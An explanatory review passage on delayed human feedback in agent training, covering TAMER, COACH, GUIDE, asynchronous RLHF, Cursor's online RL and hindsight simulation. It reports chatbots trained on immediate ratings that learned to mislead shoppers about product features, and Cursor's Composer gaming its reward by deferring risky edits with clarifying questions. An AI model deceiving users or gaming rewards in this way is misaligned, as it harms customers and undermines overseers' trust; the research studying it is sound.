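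The model changes only when the trainer presses a key, because silence might mean that the trainer is satisfied or has stopped watching. The agent also doesn't explore at random. If it keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer keeps disapproving until the model's prediction for another action is higher, and the agent then tries that one. This works as long as the trainer recognises bad actions, but the agent may never try a better action that the trainer doesn't know about.

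When the agent acts several times a second, a key press could refer to any of several recent steps. Knox and Stone give each step a share of the credit equal to the probability that the feedback was aimed at it:

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\, dx$$

Step $i$ began $t_i$ seconds before the key press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, and $f$ is the probability density of the trainer's delay. Suppose the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, each step lasts 0.15 seconds, and the trainer presses the key just as a step ends. The credit for each step is the part of it that falls between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before the key press, divided by the 0.4 seconds in that range:

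| Step | Seconds before the key press | Part within the range | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second latest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The latest step gets no credit because nobody reacts in under 0.2 seconds. The algorithm then compares the trainer's signal with the average of the model's predictions for the recent steps, weighted by credit. If the signal is +1 and the average prediction is 0.4, the average is 0.6 too low, so training raises the predictions, mainly for the steps with the most credit.

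The formula assumes that each key press is about a single step. Knox and Stone accept that this is sometimes wrong but expect it to do little harm, since the formula spreads the credit over neighbouring steps.

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two tasks, with trainers who knew nothing about the algorithm. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task couldn't program. In *Tetris*, an action is the final position of a falling piece, so the agent acted less than once a second and the trainer could judge each action separately. Nine people trained *Tetris* agents. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 66 lines per game by the third game of the next run. A standard reinforcement-learning method that Knox and Stone ran themselves reached about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games.

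The other task, Mountain Car, needed the credit formula. A simulated car sits between two hills and must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. It acts about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone used the delay range from the example above. Nineteen people trained agents for 20 attempts at a time. On average, these agents did better than a standard method tuned for fast learning. For the first five attempts, they also did better than a version of that method tuned for 20 attempts, and after that the two were about equal. The results depended heavily on the trainer. The five best trainers' agents beat both versions, while the five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts.

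With enough practice, methods without a human trainer scored much higher. A genetic algorithm cleared about 586,000 lines per game of *Tetris* after 3,000 games, although it learned almost nothing in the first 500. Most of the human trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Human feedback was more useful for reaching a decent level quickly than for mastering a game that the computer could easily play thousands of times. Learning quickly matters most when each attempt takes a lot of time or money.

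### When the same action earns praise and then blame

TAMER's model predicts one signal for each action in each situation. This makes sense only if the trainer would judge the same action the same way each time. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers become stricter as the agent improves, but didn't test this.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether the agent's earlier behaviour affects the feedback it gets. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After every step, the trainer gave feedback on a slider from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

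The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance, although the trainers didn't know it. Each trainer watched three walks. In the first two, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the best route. In the third walk, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the feedback for the first step of that walk, which was identical for everyone:

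| Earlier behaviour | Average feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Best route | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to praise a step if the dog had previously done worse and criticise the same step if the dog hadn't. Individual responses varied a lot, and the difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. The researchers told participants beforehand whether their dog was bad, alright or good, so the experiment can't separate the effect of what people saw from the effect of what they were told. But both affect a real trainer's expectations, and an algorithm designed for fixed standards will misinterpret the resulting feedback either way.

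MacGlashan and colleagues suggest treating the trainer's signal as an estimate of the action's advantage over the policy's average. Suppose walking through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 5 and the best route 10. For a dog that nearly always walks through the green squares, the detour has an advantage of about 5. For a dog that already takes the best route, it has an advantage of about −5. The feedback participants gave these two dogs in the experiment fits this account. For a dog that already takes the detour, the advantage is zero, but participants gave that dog clearly negative feedback. They seem to have punished it for failing to improve, which the theory doesn't predict.

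Their algorithm is called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It is a policy gradient method that puts the trainer's signal in place of the calculated advantage. The real-time version makes two updates at every step:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $f$ is the trainer's signal and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. COACH accounts for the trainer's reaction delay by applying feedback to what the agent was doing a fixed number of steps, $d$, earlier. It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, $e$, a fading record of the changes to $\theta$ that would make recent actions more likely. At each step the trace shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$, so older actions receive less of the feedback.

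The researchers tried COACH on a wheeled robot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They set $d$ to 6, a shift of about 0.2 seconds. People typically take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond, so the shift covered the shortest delays and the trace covered the rest. For ordinary feedback of +1 or −1, $\lambda$ was 0.95, so an action's share of the feedback halved with about every 0.45 seconds further back in time. The trainer could also press a button worth +4, for which $\lambda$ was 0.9999. The share then halved only about every four minutes back, so one press could reinforce a long sequence of behaviour.

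The trainer used this button in a technique borrowed from animal training. After the robot had learned to follow a pink ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, then pressed +4 to reinforce everything it had done on the way. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. It learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes.

TAMER learned three of the five behaviours and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one demonstration, the trainer taught the robot to stay still near the ball by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession. The robot then learned to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward. The model had come to predict much more reward than one press for staying still, so the single press lowered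 that prediction below the one for driving forward. With COACH, any positive signal makes the action more likely. The comparison shows a weakness in TAMER, but one of the researchers did all the training, so it doesn't show how well ordinary users would do with COACH.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), by Shah, Halpern and colleagues, later found that COACH can settle on a suboptimal policy because it ignores the discount factor. It may prefer a large, distant reward when the task favours a smaller, sooner one. Shah and colleagues proved that a discounted version converges for three kinds of feedback: a reward for each step, a label of right or wrong, and the advantage. The proof assumes that the trainer uses the chosen kind consistently. Their algorithm doesn't shift feedback in time to account for slow reactions.

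### Longer delays in harder tasks

The original TAMER used a simple linear model that couldn't handle raw images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced it with a neural network and tested the new system on the Atari game *Bowling*. TAMER compares the trainer's signal with a weighted average of its predictions for recent steps, while Deep TAMER compares the signal with the prediction for each step separately, giving more weight to the steps the signal more likely refers to. It also stores every signal with the steps it might refer to and trains on them repeatedly, which matters because a 15-minute session produced only about 1,000 signals.

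Nine people trained agents for 15 minutes each. Six of the agents then played better than their trainers, and on average the agents beat a professional game tester. The original TAMER and two standard deep-learning methods learned nothing useful in the same time.

Warnell and colleagues got better results when they spread the assumed reaction delay evenly from 0.2 to 4 seconds than when they used a curve from the original TAMER work that peaks at well under a second. Trainers had usually waited to see how many pins fell, so their feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw, much longer than it takes to press a key. The narrow curve gives only about 1% of the credit to actions that far back, while the wide range gives them about half. The right delay therefore depends on what people wait to see as well as on how fast they react, and a setting that works for one game may fail for another.

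*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) simplified the problem by asking for continuous feedback. The trainer moves a mouse pointer up and down in a window, instead of pressing keys, to show how well the agent is doing at each moment. Because the signal is continuous, the software can shift all of it back by a constant amount, 2 seconds for *Bowling* and 1 second for two maze games. The researchers chose these values by trying the system themselves. The agent adds the shifted feedback to the game's own occasional rewards. Meanwhile, a neural network learns to imitate the trainer and takes over giving feedback after ten minutes.

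Fifty people with no experience of the tasks trained agents this way, a much larger group than in most earlier studies. In the maze games, the agents' success rates were up to 40 percentage points higher than those of agents trained with an improved version of Deep TAMER. In *Bowling* the methods performed about equally. The higher success rates in the maze games can't be attributed to the time shift alone, because the GUIDE agents also received the game's rewards, while the Deep TAMER agents learned only from people.

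Using the same time shift for every trainer also has a drawback, because some trainers react faster than others. In a hide-and-seek game, trainers' scores on a reaction test were related to how well their agents did. Zhang and colleagues think this is because faster feedback lines up better with the action it concerns. An obvious next step would be to measure each trainer's delay before training begins, since the participants had already taken a reaction test.

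### Late rescues

When a person takes control of a robot to prevent an accident, the timing of the takeover is also feedback. It shows that something had gone wrong, though possibly well before the person stepped in. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the operator takes over just before the robot would crash, the recording shows how to steer away from a tree at the last moment but not how to stay on the path. An agent that imitates the operator learns to recover from the mistake without learning to avoid it, so the operator has to keep rescuing it.

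People step in late because they are distracted, because a small error isn't visible until it has grown, or because they trust the agent to correct itself. People trust the agent more often as it improves, so delays may get longer during training.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated human-shaped robot, using a program in place of the operator so that they could control the delay. They trained the robot on three equally large sets of takeovers. Its average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long delays.

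An earlier method, EIL, treats whatever the agent did just before a takeover as bad. This is reasonable if the operator reacts quickly. If the operator might be 30 steps late, the 30 steps before the takeover probably include some good driving as well as the mistake, so treating them all as bad mislabels the good steps.

Zhu and colleagues instead ask the operator how late each takeover was, on a scale from 1 to 4. A 1 means that the agent had made only a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown. A 2 covers significant mistakes, such as one that would lead to a crash within ten steps, and a 3 means that a crash was imminent. A 4 means that the operator was too late. These ratings stand for how much error the operator was willing to tolerate, $\alpha$. The method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), then compares a segment $i$ that ended in a takeover with a segment $j$ that didn't.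 If the operator was at least as tolerant during $i$ as during $j$, then

$$\text{cost}_i > \alpha_i \geq \alpha_j \geq \text{cost}_j$$

so segment $i$ must have contained more error. If the operator was less tolerant during $i$, the comparison proves nothing, because the quiet segment might have been just as bad while the operator was looking elsewhere.

A model learns a cost for each step from these comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Steps that occur often before takeovers and rarely in quiet segments get high costs. The policy then learns to imitate the operator wherever the operator was driving and to avoid high-cost actions everywhere else. A second training signal stops the model from learning unrealistic costs by adding random errors to the operator's actions and assigning each altered action a cost equal to the size of its error.

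Human operators supervised a simulated car in three kinds of traffic. The table gives the share of test drives that ended early because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side. The first method, HG-DAgger, imitates what the operator did after taking over.

| | HG-DAgger | EIL | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 44% | 40% |

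On the highway, the LfDI car also travelled nearly twice as far as the HG-DAgger car, at a slightly lower speed. At the roundabout, it completed 72% of its drives, compared with 61% for the HG-DAgger car. At the intersection, the two cars completed about the same number of drives, partly because other simulated cars often crashed and blocked the road.

The highway result is impressive, but it is also the most favourable case. The car drove badly at first, so the operators provided more than 2,200 takeovers, the most in any of the experiments. The ratings also mattered, since the share of drives that ended early rose from 34% to 58% when the researchers replaced the operators' ratings with the requested level of tolerance. All the tests took place in simulation, and an operator on a real robot would have to rate lateness as well as prevent accidents. However, the operator can give the ratings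 after all the driving is over, and one number per takeover is not much extra work.

### Verdicts on an older policy

Reviewers who judge recordings can rewind, so reaction time matters less. But their verdicts may be out of date by the time training uses them, because the policy or the reviewers' standards have changed.

A change in the policy matters less if the verdicts train a reward model, because a reviewer's preference between two clips still applies to those clips after the policy changes. But the improved agent may do things that appear in neither clip, a problem seen in the *Pong* agents whose comparisons all came at the start.

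The virtual-dog experiment suggests that the meaning of a verdict can also change. If a reviewer approves an action in January and rejects it in March because they now expect more, a training set that combines both months contains opposite labels for the same action. An algorithm that assumes fixed standards will treat the disagreement as random error and learn a value between the two.

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) found signs of this in the recordings of GUIDE's 50 trainers. The trainers had often given very different scores to nearly identical clips from different times in the session. The scores alone don't show whether the trainers had changed their standards or stopped paying attention.

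Their solution is to compare clips only if the trainer scored them within about five seconds of each other, because the trainer's standards have little time to change in that span. Each window holds ten clips, which gives 45 pairs. If the two scores in a pair differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. A reward model learns from these comparisons instead of from the scores, so what it learns is not affected if the trainer scores everything ten points lower by the end of the session.

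Agents trained on these comparisons clearly did better than GUIDE agents in all three games when the feedback came from the 15 trainers who scored highest on tests of cognitive skill. Removing the time window made the results worse, which supports the idea that standards drift. With all 50 trainers, the method did slightly worse than GUIDE in one maze game, so it doesn't make up for careless feedback. A version that combined the reward models of all 50 people worked well in every game.

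Recording attempts allows a similar approach over longer periods. A reviewer can judge an attempt from January and one from March in the same sitting, applying the same standards to both. This takes extra time because someone has to judge the January attempt again.

### Training while the attempts are still coming in

Attempts from an out-of-date policy are a more serious problem when verdicts go straight into a policy gradient, without a reward model, because the gradient estimates how to improve the policy that produced the attempts. *On-policy* training collects a batch of attempts with the current policy, scores them, updates the policy and discards the batch. This is slow for language-model agents because some attempts take much longer than others and the computers have to wait for the last one.

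*Asynchronous* training avoids the wait. Some computers keep producing attempts while others update the policy, so the policy may be several updates ahead by the time an attempt is used. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues brought this approach to RLHF in a 2025 conference paper, *Faster, more efficient RLHF through off-policy asynchronous learning*. Lambert notes that longer gaps between updates would make it easier to spread training over several data centres, but that keeping the training stable is one of the main challenges. The title of a 2026 paper, *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, suggests that training can collapse.

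The PipelineRL system goes further and updates the policy in the middle of an attempt, so the attempt comes from a mixture of old and new policies, as SemiAnalysis explains. Training can tolerate some of this, but the agent learns less well from attempts that are too old. SemiAnalysis still considers asynchronous methods essential for large training runs, because waiting would waste too much computing power.

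The usual way to correct for an older policy is to give each attempt an *importance weight*, the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{h} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_h \mid s_h)}$$

Suppose the old policy picked "meals" 30% of the time and the new one picks it 60% of the time. An old attempt that includes this choice gets twice the weight, because the new policy makes that choice twice as often. But the ratios for each action multiply, so small changes can produce a large weight. If each of 20 actions has become 20% more likely, the attempt's weight is $1.2^{20}$, or about 38.

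A few attempts can then dominate the whole update. A common measure of this is the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. If nine attempts have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 38, the effective sample size is about 1.5, so the ten verdicts are worth little more than one. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a collapse in this number reliably predicts erratic updates. Its method takes smaller steps when the effective sample size is low. In tests on mathematics, reasoning and tool use, this kept training stable even when the attempts came from a policy 128 updates old.

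Other groups reduce the delay or choose algorithms that are less affected by it. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GRPO makes the problem worse, because it can't use an attempt until every other attempt at the same task is complete. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) presents a system that overlaps practice and training but still trains only on attempts by the current policy. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) shows that a simple method designed for older attempts can match or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming. Much of the damage therefore comes from using old data with algorithms designed for fresh data, rather than from the age of the data itself.

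It is unclear how much of this applies to human verdicts. A program can grade a mathematics answer almost immediately, so the delays in these studies come mostly from the computers. If a developer updates the policy every ten minutes, 128 updates take about 21 hours. A reviewer who returns a verdict the next day would be close to that limit, and one who takes three days would be far beyond it. Importance weights also correct only for changes in the policy, not for a reviewer becoming stricter since the attempt.

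### Products that learn from their users

Another way to reduce labelling delay is to use the reactions of people who are already using the product. Cursor, the maker of a code editor, does this with Tab, a feature that predicts the programmer's next edit. Programmers press the Tab key to accept a suggestion, and Cursor trains the model on which suggestions they accept and reject. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so there is plenty of feedback. Cursor releases new versions throughout the day, and according to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, releasing a version and collecting the feedback for the next round of training takes one and a half to two hours.

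A version of Cursor's Tab model released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, as C# Corner reported in *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The two figures should be read together because a model can raise its acceptance rate simply by withholding suggestions when its confidence is low, which is partly what users want from autocomplete.

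Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. It collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people's interactions with the current version, converts their responses into rewards and produces a new version every five hours. Composer 1.5 showed modest gains in real use. Its edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers.

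Because the cycle is short, nearly all the feedback concerns the current policy or one that is only hours old. For the same reason, the feedback can't cover problems that take longer to appear, such as a bug that shows up a week later.

Even when feedback is usually instant, a system needs a rule for when to stop waiting for it. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a version of the Tab loop in RLinf, an open-source training system. RLinf counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer spends twelve seconds reading a long suggestion before deciding to accept it, the suggestion has already been counted as rejected, and the model is trained to treat it as bad. This is another case of the reaction-delay problem, and a fixed limit is likely to penalise long or unfamiliar suggestions more than short,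 obvious ones.

### How much delay costs in theory

Theorists have worked out how much late feedback slows learning in the worst case. Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, study an agent that makes $K$ attempts of $H$ steps each, with $S$ possible situations and $A$ possible actions. Each step has a loss, a negative reward that the agent tries to keep small. The agent sees its trajectory immediately, but the losses for an attempt may arrive many attempts later. The total delay, $D$, is the sum of these delays over all attempts.

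With high probability, the agent's total shortfall compared with the best fixed policy grows no faster than

$$H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAK} + H^3\sqrt{D}$$

apart from constants, logarithmic factors and terms that don't grow with $K$ or $D$. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning, and the second is the additional cost of delay. Because of the square root, four times as much total delay only doubles the second term.

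If every verdict arrives 100 attempts late, the total delay is about $100K$, and the second term is $10 H^3 \sqrt{K}$. This term divided by the number of attempts still shrinks towards zero as the agent practises, so a constant delay slows learning but doesn't prevent it. But the agent needs 100 times as many attempts as it would with a delay of one attempt to bring the average loss from the delay down to the same level. Earlier work had proved that no algorithm can avoid a loss that grows as $\sqrt{D}$ in the worst case.

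The algorithm even delays some feedback on purpose. To evaluate a policy, it must estimate how often that policy reaches each situation. It does this using later attempts, chosen to statistically resemble attempts by the older policy, and keeps updating the policy in the meantime. This delay adds no more to the bound than ordinary estimation errors do.

The theorem is about *adversarial losses*, not human judgement. An imaginary opponent picks the losses for every attempt before training begins and can vary them from one attempt to the next in any way. The theorem therefore covers an evaluator whose standards drift for reasons unrelated to the agent, but not one who reacts to what the agent does, as the people who trained the virtual dog did. It also assumes that the agent eventually receives a separate loss for each step it took, which is far more detail than a single "rejected" on an expense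 claim.

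## Judging a task before its consequences are known

Feedback can also come too early. Suppose an agent books a flight with a 40-minute connection. The traveller gives the booking five stars that afternoon, but finds out only three weeks later whether 40 minutes was enough. The *outcome delay* is the time between the end of a task and when people can see its real consequences. Methods that deal with slow reactions and slow labelling don't help here, because the traveller doesn't yet know how the connection will turn out.

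Someone who rates a travel booking before the trip has to predict whether the flight connection will work. The agent can raise the rating by finding a better connection or by telling the rater that 40 minutes is plenty at this airport. Training on the rating reinforces both. People who judge an unfinished clip also guess how it will continue, but the clip doesn't include a message from the agent meant to persuade them.

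### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, analyse this problem for chatbots that advise customers. When the conversation ends, the customer has certain beliefs, $z$, and the world is in some state, $s$. For example, a television either has 8K resolution or lacks it. The customer then acts, and $EU(s, z)$ is the total reward they can expect from acting on beliefs $z$ when the world is in state $s$. There are two ways to value the conversation:

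$$V_{\text{fore}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s, z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hind}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\left[EU(s, z)\right]$$

The *foresight value* averages over the states the customer considers likely, $b$. The *hindsight value* averages over the states predicted by a *world model*, $P^W$, which is a program that predicts outcomes, in this case without access to the conversation. The chatbot's words can change what the customer buys under either definition, but they can change how good the purchase looks only under the foresight value.

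Suppose there is a 10% chance that a cheap television has 8K. Buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If an honest chatbot says that 8K is unlikely, the customer buys nothing, so the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If a pushy chatbot persuades the customer that the chance is 95%, the customer buys the television. The foresight value, based on the customer's belief, is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but the expected hindsight value, based on the true chance, is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The pushy chatbot is therefore favoured by training on foresight but not by training on hindsight, which favours the honest one.

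Letting real customers suffer the consequences would be slow and ethically dubious, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences. The customer talks to the chatbot and decides, the world model produces the result, and the evaluator gives a verdict after seeing both the conversation and the result. They call this method *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, or RLHS.

### If the simulation is wrong

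According to Liang and colleagues, the argument holds even if the world model is inaccurate. The chatbot's words can't affect the model's errors, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them.

When the errors are random, training needs more data but still moves in the right direction. If the simulation gives the wrong result 20% of the time, the average reward is −0.6 instead of −1 for a bad purchase and 0.6 instead of 1 for a good one.

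Systematic errors, by contrast, can reward bad advice. Suppose the world model gives every cheap television an 80% chance of having 8K. The pushy chatbot now scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the honest one still scores 0, so training produces a chatbot that pushes cheap televisions. The chatbot has learned what the simulation overrates, as robots do in a faulty simulator, without manipulating the forecast. Independence removes the reward for misleading the evaluator about the outcome, but good advice still requires a reasonably accurate simulation.

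The paper's theorem concerns another kind of error, which comes from ending the simulation too soon. If the evaluator sees $N$ steps of consequences, the part they miss can change the comparison between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards for a step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 9 points with no hindsight and about 0.05 after 50 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, where distant consequences matter more, it is still about 60 points after 50 steps. The bound doesn't cover a simulation that predicts the wrong events.

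### A five-star rating for a bad purchase

To test the method, Liang and colleagues needed a measure of how well the customer really did. Suppose a customer must have 8K, and the cheapest television with 8K costs $1,000:

| What the customer does | Utility |
|---|---|
| Buys the $1,000 set | 1 |
| Pays $1,250 for another set with 8K | 1,000 / 1,250 = 0.8 |
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys an $800 set without 8K | −1 |

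If the chatbot falsely claims that the $800 set has 8K, the customer thinks they have found a bargain and may rate the service 5 out of 5, but the sale scores −1. The measure is crude because a wasted $800 counts the same as a wasted $8,000, and paying twice the necessary price still scores higher than buying nothing.

The researchers had chatbots advise customers on shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. The chatbot could see a table of features for three options, and the customer had to ask about them. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models from 2023 and 2024. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers, the outcomes and the evaluators. In each comparison, the simulated evaluator chose which of two chatbots had given the more satisfying service. Each of the three tasks had 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

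When evaluators gave their ratings right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training while utility fell below zero. In the shopping task, Llama-2-7B trained with PPO finished with nearly all ratings at 5 and an average utility of −0.71. The only negative score is −1, for buying an item without the required feature, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought such an item.

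With hindsight, utility rose to 0.18 and the average rating to about 3.8. The researchers also tried DPO, which trains directly on the comparisons without a reward model. Its utility was −0.51 with immediate feedback and again 0.18 with hindsight. PPO did more damage than DPO when the feedback was misleading.

One conversation illustrates the behavior that training on immediate ratings produced. Two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,860 and $1,438, and the listing for a third, at $1,010, didn't state its resolution. The chatbot correctly identified the two 8K sets but then recommended the third as the cheapest one with 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

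Liang and colleagues also tested a weaker simulation, in which Llama-2-7B predicted the outcomes itself. Utility with PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This is encouraging, but the outcome depended on a feature in a table, which made it much easier to predict than whether a 40-minute connection will work.

Hindsight about the chosen product also leaves out the alternatives. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 model did. The customer got the right racks and could not tell that they had overpaid. The utility was 770/950, or 0.81. In a further condition, ratings and utility were closer together because evaluators saw the full set of outcome information, but in real life nobody finds out how every rejected option would have turned out.

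### Real shoppers and other tests

The study with people used two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Each of the 200 participants received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the versions, decided whether to buy a product, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

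| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A shop that compared the chatbots by their first ratings would have seen practically no difference. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings did not correlate significantly with utility. The purchases were imaginary and the exercise took about five minutes, so the study provides little evidence about consequences that unfold over months.

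The main experiments also relied on simulated evaluators. In a separate check, the evaluators' choices matched those of a majority of people in all ten scenarios. But with only ten scenarios, an evaluator that agreed with the majority just 74% of the time would still match it in all of them about one time in twenty.

Training on shopping also affected other behaviour. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot invented information, Llama-3-8B correctly classified 57% of question-and-answer examples before this training, 50% (no better than guessing) after training on immediate feedback, and 58% after training with hindsight. In a privacy test, the model originally refused to answer 62% of sensitive questions, compared with 58% after training on immediate feedback and 71% after training with hindsight. The hindsight-trained model also did better on TruthfulQA, which tests for common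 falsehoods. Misleading feedback about shopping can therefore make a small model less reliable on other tasks, but training with hindsight sometimes improved only slightly on the original model.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later tested models from the same experiments and found that their indifference to the truth increased systematically after training on immediate feedback. This supports the original diagnosis, but it isn't an independent replication because the trained models were the same.

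### The case for rewarding forecasts

*MONA* (2025) gives the agent, after each action, any immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much the action improved future prospects. What happens later doesn't affect the reward for that action.

An agent trained on later outcomes can learn a multi-step plan that earns a high reward in a way the overseer neither understands nor wants. Such a plan earns nothing extra if every step has to look useful to the overseer. The agent can still win approval for a single misleading step, but *MONA* describes this problem as easier to deal with.

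The television experiments show that a single misleading step can be a serious problem when the evaluator has no information except the agent's claims. *MONA* is therefore more attractive when the overseer can check those claims, while hindsight is more attractive when the outcome is easy to predict or observe and hard for the agent to fake.

### Waiting for the real outcome

Developers can avoid forecasts by waiting for real outcomes, but these depend on luck as well as on the agent. Suppose auditors query 6% of carelessly prepared expense claims and 4% of careful ones. A developer would need about 1,900 claims of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Someone would also have to keep records linking each claim to an employee until the audit.

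Using public events avoids the privacy problem. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to predict whether an event will happen by a certain date and rewards it according to what happened. The model's prediction does not affect the outcome. An agent that acts, such as by booking a flight, is harder to assess because the traveller learns how the chosen flight went but not how the rejected one would have gone.

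Cursor's programming agent, Composer, learns from outcomes that appear much sooner. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the agent receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. This feedback is noisy, so training needs large batches.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as tasks get longer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

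### Early indicators

A developer can also use early events to predict the final outcome. The best evidence comes from Spotify, which wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be playing two months later. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a score that multiplies the estimated probability that someone will try a show by the estimated number of days they will then play it over the next 60. A show that 10% of people try and then play on 5 days scores 0.5, while one that 6% try and then play on 12 days scores 0.72.

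The second number takes 60 days to observe, so the existing system had no specific information about new shows and gave them a standard estimate. The new method learns from older shows how listening in the first days relates to listening over the full period. It then updates its estimate for a new show every day and tracks the estimate's uncertainty.

In simulations based on real listening data, the method did almost as well as a hypothetical system that had all 60 days of data immediately. A system that used only whether people came back on the second day did poorly. The method lost its advantage over waiting when the researchers removed what it had learned from older shows, so it needs similar cases whose outcomes are already known.

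Spotify then ran a two-month test involving hundreds of millions of users. Listening days per recommendation rose by more than 50% for new shows. Across all shows on the tested part of the home page, they rose by 7%, although people tried slightly fewer new podcasts. Spotify now uses the method in its main product. The method requires a daily record of what each person plays, and it still measures only whether people listened, not whether they were glad they did.

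Indicators become less reliable when the agent can influence them directly. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Their late outcome was whether the user came back over the following days. They used this instead of symptom questionnaires, which burden users and which many stop answering.

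Choosing replies by their predicted effect on return visits achieved less than half the improvement of choosing them by a weighted combination of 26 signals, such as whether the user gained an insight or complained. One reply makes little difference to whether somebody returns, so return visits alone hardly separate good replies from bad ones. But relying on any single signal was risky, because rewarding longer user messages in simulated conversations increased signs of distress and led users to dwell on their problems.

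The combination avoided these effects in simulation and increased long-term retention in a live test. However, a user who returns to the chatbot, Ash, may be recovering or may have become dependent on it. Zhu and colleagues, who work for the company that makes Ash, point to earlier evidence that people who use it more also improve more, but this is only a correlation.

### Asking again later

In a follow-up rating, the same person judges the work again after seeing the result. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces BITE, a browser extension that collects these ratings. For example, a user asks a chatbot for travel advice and rates the answer straight away. If a booking confirmation later arrives by email, the extension prompts the user to say whether the advice influenced their decision and whether they would now rate it differently.

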